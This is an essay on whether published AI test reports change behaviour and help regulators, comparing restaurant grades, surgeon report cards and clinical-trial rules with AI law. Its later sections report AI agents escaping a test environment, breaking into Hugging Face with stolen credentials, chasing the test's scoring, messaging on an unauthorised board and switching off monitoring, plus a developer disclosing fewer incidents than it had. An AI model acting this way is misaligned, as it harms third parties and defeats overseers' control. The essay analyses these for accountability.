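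In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the fall relative to the whole of California, but accepted that it was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is hard to reconcile with the larger fall in Orange County, and the end of an outbreak explains both falls.

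Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so the evidence that diners cared about the grades still stands. But without the hospital figures, nobody can be sure how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, but lenient inspectors could also explain that increase.

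Most AI reports are unlikely to influence users as much as restaurant grades influence diners. A restaurant's grade is a single letter that people see just before they choose, and they can usually eat somewhere else. County inspectors do the testing, and they carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003. A system card, by contrast, is a long document on the developer's website, mostly about the developer's own tests.

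### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients, by hospital and by surgeon. Deaths among these patients fell in New York, and several studies concluded that publishing the rates had greatly improved care.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, offered the less flattering explanation that surgeons were operating on healthier people. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that no adjustment includes.

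Suppose 100 people at one hospital need a bypass. Eighty are fairly healthy and would have a 2% risk of dying after surgery. The other 20 are frail in ways the adjustment misses, and their risk is 10% with surgery and 20% without it.

| | Hospital operates on all 100 | Hospital turns away 15 frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.5% |
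| Expected deaths among all 100 people | 3.6 | 5.1 |

The hospital's published result improves by almost a third while more people die.

To detect this, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they then had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who has a heart attack. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

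Bypass operations became more common in the two states, but only among healthier patients, who did not measurably benefit. Patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. The effect on deaths was less clear. In a separate survey that the researchers cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

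The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest patients ended up at teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues had data only for the first few years, and they do not think report cards are harmful in general. They blame the two states' decision to report on everyone who had an operation, which a surgeon can refuse to perform, rather than on everyone with the illness.

AI companies could do the same. A company that sells a benefits agency a tool for flagging claims could program it to return "no result" for people with irregular earnings, whom it often flags wrongly. The published error rate would fall, but those claimants would have to wait for a manual check. A report should therefore count every case that reaches the tool, including those for which it returns no result.

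Surgeons may also have read the quality reports more closely than patients did. Kolstad's *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (2013) found that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded four times as strongly to news about their own performance as to profit incentives. According to a Knowledge at Wharton article, Kolstad thinks quality reports meant to change consumers' behaviour may be aimed at the wrong group.

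Engineers probably have professional pride too, but surgeons learned something new from the report cards, while a developer that publishes its own test already knows the result. The equivalent for AI would be a comparison with rivals or a test by somebody else.

### What a stated accuracy does to users

People who use an AI system have to decide whether to believe each answer. *Model cards* were supposed to help with this, but *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance was useful, or to whom.

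In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether telling people a model's test accuracy changes what they do. In their first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Each person made a guess, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers told some people that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and gave others no figure. The model's predictions were the same for every group.

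The stated accuracy significantly affected how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far. After that, the stated accuracy had a smaller effect. In a second experiment, some people learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, and from then on they took little or no notice of its stated accuracy.

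A published figure can change behaviour whether or not it suits the decision being made. The benefits tool is 94.9% accurate overall, yet only 27% of its flags are correct. A caseworker who knew only the overall accuracy would be better off with no figure, because they might trust the flags far too much and stop payments that should have been reviewed.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same dating task but also showed people how confident the model was in each prediction. Whether people followed the model generally depended more on its overall accuracy, stated or observed, than on its confidence. Participants also seemed to rely too heavily on the accuracy they saw in a small number of trials. If a model gets 16 of 20 predictions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A proper test on thousands of similar cases is a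 much better guide to accuracy than a user's first impressions.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT and used a low-stakes task with yes-or-no predictions, so they are weak evidence about doctors making serious decisions or people using a chatbot that gives fluent arguments for its answers. They also measured trust in a single sentence about accuracy, which is much easier to absorb than a full test report.

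### Do model cards change which model people choose?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In October 2022, about 43% of the platform's 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Most of the 32,111 cards described how the developer had trained the model, but only 15.4% had a section on evaluation and 17.4% had one on limitations. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had a section on evaluation and 39% had one on limitations.

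Developers may write better cards for models that are already popular, so these figures don't show that cards attract users. Liang and colleagues therefore ran a small test. One of them, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of similar models that got no new card.

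| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Models that got a card | 26 | 16 |
| Change in their weekly downloads | +2.2% | +29.0% |
| Change for similar models without a new card | +2.4% | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but the result appeared in 16 models and not in the other 26, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

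The study did not measure whether anyone picked a safer or more suitable model, and more downloads would not show that they had. Installation instructions in a model card may attract users to a bad model, and an honest account of a model's failures might do the most good by discouraging downloads.

### Consumers

Health care has the longest record of publishing results for ordinary people to use. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies and rated the overall evidence of benefit as moderate. In this review, "moderate" means that more than half of the studies found a significant positive effect, however small, so the individual results are more informative.

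In one American trial in the review, researchers gave some pregnant women information about hospitals' caesarean rates. Of these women, 6.8% chose a hospital with a low rate, compared with 7.0% of those without the information. In another trial, in Michigan, people encouraged to use a report on primary care doctors chose doctors with higher patient satisfaction but not significantly better clinical quality.

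Given the Michigan result, many people would probably go by user ratings if a chatbot report put them next to test results. Those ratings could be misleading, because users liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

The restaurant cards suggest that consumers need one simple result, in a fixed format, at the moment they choose. But Phillip Leslie warned in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that such grades don't suit every market. Some health insurance customers, for example, care most about price and others about quality.

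A single safety grade for chatbots would have to combine speed, warmth, caution and accuracy, which users value differently, whereas nearly everyone wants a restaurant kitchen to be clean. A narrower figure would be easier to use. For instance, an app store could show how often a companion chatbot tried to stop test users from leaving, which a parent would understand without knowing anything about AI. The restaurant and hospital studies can't show whether parents would act on it.

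### Professional buyers

Organisations that buy for many people seem to make more use of published results. In a New York study that Prang and colleagues include, surgeons with higher death rates than expected were less likely to win contracts. Dranove and colleagues note that many private insurers and large employers used hospital death rates to decide which doctors and hospitals to include in their networks. These buyers had staff to read the figures and could refuse to contract with a doctor or hospital.

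A buyer of AI can also write a test result into the contract. Suppose the benefits agency's contract requires about 27% of the tool's flags to be correct, the same rate as in the company's test. The agency can check this because it investigates every flag. If the tool flags 670 claims in the first few months, about 180 should turn out to be ineligible. If staff find only 120, bad luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall, and the agency could demand a new test or its money back.

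A bank that uses a credit-scoring system can see which borrowers fail to repay, but it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The system could wrongly reject thousands of women and still appear to perform very well among accepted customers. Because the bank's own records can't reveal these errors, which matter most to applicants, it needs a report that explains how the system's developer estimated them.

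Even a good contract protects the people affected only if the buyer wants to protect them. The British police forces that lobbied to keep biased face-matching software had enough purchasing power to demand such protection.

### People who did not choose the system

In *Citizen perspectives on the use of publicly reported primary care performance information*, patients in three Canadian provinces saw lack of choice as a major barrier to using published performance information to choose a doctor. Almost all already had a doctor but didn't feel able to find a better one.

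Someone whom a benefits tool has flagged has even less choice, and needs evidence to help challenge a mistake. Error rates can help, but a flagged person needs to know how often the tool's flags are wrong, and the usual rates don't measure that. For example, the tool wrongly flags 14% of entitled people with irregular earnings, but this doesn't mean that 86% of its flags in that group are right.

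Suppose that 40 of the tool's 180 correct flags also concerned people with irregular earnings.

| Claimants | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 196 | 40 | 83% |
| Everyone else | 294 | 140 | 68% |
| Total | 490 | 180 | 73% |

A cleaner with irregular earnings could tell the agency that, in the company's own test, more than four in five flags on people like her were mistakes. This would be a strong reason to check her payslips before stopping her payments, though it would not prove that her flag was wrong. She could make this argument only if the report gave the numbers of correct and wrong flags for each group, and developers could easily leave those numbers out.

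She would also need to know that a tool had flagged her, what it had got wrong and whom to ask for a review. The agency could include this information, with a short summary of the test results, in the letter telling her about the investigation. None of the studies of hospitals, restaurants or stated accuracy tested whether published error rates help people overturn wrong decisions, so the argument that they do is reasonable but lacks direct evidence.

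### Can other people do the reading?

Defenders of disclosure often argue that few people need to read the reports, because journalists, researchers and rating bodies will read them for everyone else. This sometimes works. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in which researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, which posted restaurants' hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell 12% relative to the others. When Yelp added a prominent alert for the worst offenders, purchase intentions fell a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second one.

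Other intermediaries have had less effect. The women in the trial on caesareans got their information from a website run by the Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals, and it did not affect their choices. Even family doctors, who have expert knowledge and directly influence patients' choices, did not always respond to published results. In a Dutch trial that Prang and colleagues include, doctors who received report cards sent more breast cancer patients to the hospitals that scored better, but did not change their referrals for cataracts or for hip and knee replacements.

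Journalists and police commissioners brought the AI face-matching results to the public, and researchers collected New York's hiring audits, though the audits were hard to find. Rating bodies can introduce errors of their own, as when Chatbot Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 that the public could not use. Yelp's task was easier because the city had already inspected the restaurants and scored them on one scale, whereas companies that sell credit-scoring systems choose their own measures.

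Intermediaries also focus on systems that many people want to read about. A new model from OpenAI gets dozens of reviews within days, but a benefits tool used by one small agency may never get any. The only people with a strong reason to read its test report may be the claimants it flags and the advice workers who help them.

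## Can regulators use the reports to find and punish violations?

A regulator can read reports that no journalist would bother with, such as one on a benefits tool. Unlike other readers, it can also demand whatever a report left out, and it can often fine a company that published a false report or none at all.

### How a report becomes evidence

Reports can help a regulator to prove at least four kinds of violation.

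| Violation | Example | What the regulator has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Missing report | A large developer releases a model in California without a transparency report | That the law covered the developer and the deadline passed |
| Broken promise | A developer's framework promises a hacking test for every new model, but it skips one | What the company promised and what it did |
| False statement | A company announces that its model cannot break into office networks, after 12 break-ins in testing | The true result and, under some laws, that the company had no good reason to believe its own claim |
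| Gap between report and incident | A chatbot that leaked nothing in testing reveals claimants' personal details | That a bad test or a false report explains the gap |

A missing report is the easiest violation to prove if everyone knows who has to publish one. New York City's hiring law failed on this point because employers decided for themselves whether it covered them. The release of a major AI model is hard to hide, but a developer near the legal threshold for computing power may be the only one who knows how much it used in training.

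A broken promise to publish something is almost as easy to prove. If the company promised to run a test or monitor its AI agents, the regulator needs internal records to prove that it didn't. The regulator also needs internal records to prove that a published figure is false, unless an employee comes forward.

A company can honestly report a clean test and still have an incident later, so the incident alone doesn't prove that the report was false. The benefits agency's chatbot leaked nothing in 300 attempts, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. If it then leaked data in 20 of 2,000 real attempts, the company could still have reported its result honestly. If it leaked data in 60 of them (3%), luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a chatbot with that leak rate would leak nothing in 300 independent attempts only about once in 9,000 tests. The regulator would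 then have to find out whether the company invented its result or had merely tried tricks that real attackers don't use. It could do this much faster if the report described the tricks and named the tested version.

### Clinical trials: a clear duty with almost no fines

American law on clinical trials makes missing reports easy to find. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The usual deadline is one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017.

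Sponsors also have to register these trials near the start, so anyone can list those with overdue results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) did this in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Of 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (64%), leaving 1,523 with no results. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and compliance had not improved since mid-2018.

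The duty may still have done some good. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) found that only 13% of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 reported within a year. The later study found a higher rate, but the two studies selected trials differently, so the rise is only rough evidence that clearer rules and more publicity helped.

Fines are unlikely to have caused any of the improvement. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, or over $3.6 million a year, but only after the sponsor has ignored a formal notice for 30 days. The FDA sent its first notice in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect. By the end of 2024, it had sent only a handful of notices and fined nobody.

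This was a failure to use evidence that was free and public. A similar list for AI would be useful, and the EU database could supply one for many high-risk systems, but the regulator's staff would still have to send the letters.

### The Digital Services Act: reports that say little

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, companies do publish their reports. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance, and publish the risk assessment and the audit report, though they may remove confidential information. Most of the large platforms published their first reports in late 2024.

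The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaign organisations, reviewed these reports in 2025 and complained that the platforms concentrated on harmful posts by users and wrote too little about their own design, such as how they choose what to show people. The reports also gave little data on whether the platforms' safeguards worked. A regulator can't easily fine a company for being vague, because the company has still produced a report.

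The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine in December 2025, charging the social network X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted data. None of these violations concerned the quality of a risk report.

The Commission's case against the online marketplace Temu is closer to what an AI regulator would have to do. In July 2025, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Temu's risk assessment was inaccurate because it relied on general information about the industry instead of details of Temu's own marketplace. Officials based this on both the assessment and a mystery shopping exercise, in which buyers were very likely to find illegal products, including baby toys.

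### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them in the order the office would normally use them. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model, and impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough to be fined, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Act treats incorrect or misleading answers the same way. This makes it much easier for the AI Office to punish a false answer than an inadequate evaluation, because it only has to show that the answer was false, not win a technical argument about what a good evaluation looks like.

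Staffing is a bigger constraint than legal power. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. If 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the Code of Practice's drafters assumed, the unit has between two and seven people for each company. Those people have to read every Model Report, follow up on incidents and test models that the companies' own engineers don't fully understand.

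National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, are less prepared. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to 高. A Europe-wide duty to document a benefits tool will have little effect in a country where nobody is responsible for requesting the documents.

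The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the time for preparation is over. The office has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for firms that build products on a model and can't get the documents they need.

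### The break-in at Hugging Face

By then, an incident had exposed a large gap in the reporting system. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

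Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR, which investigated the incident for OpenAI, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on July 21. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

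A Model Report filed on time would not have helped, because a company must file one only when it puts a model on the market, and these agents ran on experimental versions. The AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, but lawyers disagree about whether that duty applies here, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. A Commission official told Euronews that the office won't police the testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

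The Commission has the better argument about what the rule should be, because Hugging Face's customers suffer the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. It is less clear whether the Act's text supports that rule. It may also matter that, according to Stan, one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If a company sells one version of a model and loses control of another, a court will have to decide how different the versions must be for the exemption to apply.

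In October, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

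By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had found neither company in breach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would be a difficult first case, because the Commission would have to defend its view of the research exemption before it could argue about the quality of a company's risk assessment.

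### Has OpenAI broken SB 53?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they have published. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its Astra models. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), the group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of its models, but had not done so.

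An outsider can check this kind of allegation by comparing the promise with the documents on OpenAI's website. The dispute would then probably be about whether something in the system card already counts as the promised assessment, since SB 53 lets companies put their summaries there. But only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in itself, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the agents at Hugging Face did neither. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California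 in August to strengthen it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore turned to older, broader laws. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office sued OpenAI on November 16.

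The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI endangered anyone with an internet-connected computer by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from.

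Much of the case depends on comparing what OpenAI published with what it did. The company had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were misusing other organisations' resources in the weeks before the attack, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. If the state can prove this, OpenAI's safety statements will be evidence of deception.

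According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. Outsiders can't tell because, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident.

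OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He said that since the incident, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Pusateri's defence points to an awkward fact about the case, that Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He cites its disclosures that its internal agents were able to switch off monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that had found the same problems and published nothing would have given him less to quote. Some companies will conclude that candour is dangerous. But the 27 incidents that OpenAI disclosed hurt it mainly because it didn't disclose 50 or more others, so the case also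 gives companies a reason to publish everything. A legal duty would at least remove the option of publishing nothing.

Each of the two defendants faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000, less than a single fine under SB 53. If it counted a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It wants the court to order the company to change how it tests its models, which could do more for safety than any of the likely fines.

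### Other American cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. These demands have the force of a subpoena. The agency also asked about safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It has announced no findings against either company.

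No federal law requires AI developers to publish test results, so the FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. It can use that power against a company whose system card misleads consumers, even if the card was voluntary. A company can avoid that risk by not publishing a card, which is another argument for making the report compulsory.

Attorneys general from fifteen states also jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Separately, at least eight states are suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on its users, Boone reports. They allege that it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and pretends to be compassionate while preying on teenagers and other vulnerable people. These are the American cases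 closest to the EU's ban on manipulation. Tests of emotional reliance could become important evidence in them by showing what OpenAI found and when it started looking.

Private groups are trying too. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes at length the companies' warnings about their own technology, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings show that a company knew of a risk in general, but they are much weaker evidence that it handled a particular test badly.

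### What reports add to other evidence

Regulators learned about the summer's incidents mostly from sources other than test reports. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, OpenAI announced it in a blog post, and California's investigators got the figure of 80 by asking for it.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | What the company says it tested and found | The company writes it |
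| Inspection or subpoena | The records behind the report | It takes staff, and usually a reason to look |
| Incident report | Harm that the tests missed | The company has to notice the incident and accept that it counts |
| Whistleblower | Tests and incidents that the company left out | An employee has to take a personal risk |

Bot Mutiny reports that the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, has raised concerns that many incidents go unreported. A test report can't make up for missing incident reports, but it does commit a company to a specific account before anything goes wrong. Without OpenAI's public count of 27, the figure of 80 would still be alarming, but there would be no company statement for it to contradict. A whistleblower who knows about an omitted test is also more useful if the company has published a list that should have included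 it.

Reports also help a regulator choose whom to inspect. If 12 companies report how often their models escaped during testing and only one reports no escapes, that company either has excellent security or isn't looking for escapes. An inspector with time for only one visit should probably choose that company.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results, as Uuk reports. The AI Office would not have to check every report. If it reran the tests in a random 10% of them, a company with a turnover of €10 billion that falsified a report would face a 10% chance of a fine of up to €300 million, an expected cost of up to €30 million. With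 the same chance of a $1 million fine in California, the expected cost would be $100,000, which such a company could treat as a routine expense.

Random checks would also reach systems that never make the news. The benefits tool's wrong flags will look like ordinary bureaucratic mistakes, so no incident is likely to prompt an inspection. An authority could rerun the company's test on a fresh sample of claims and find out within weeks whether 27% of the flags were correct.
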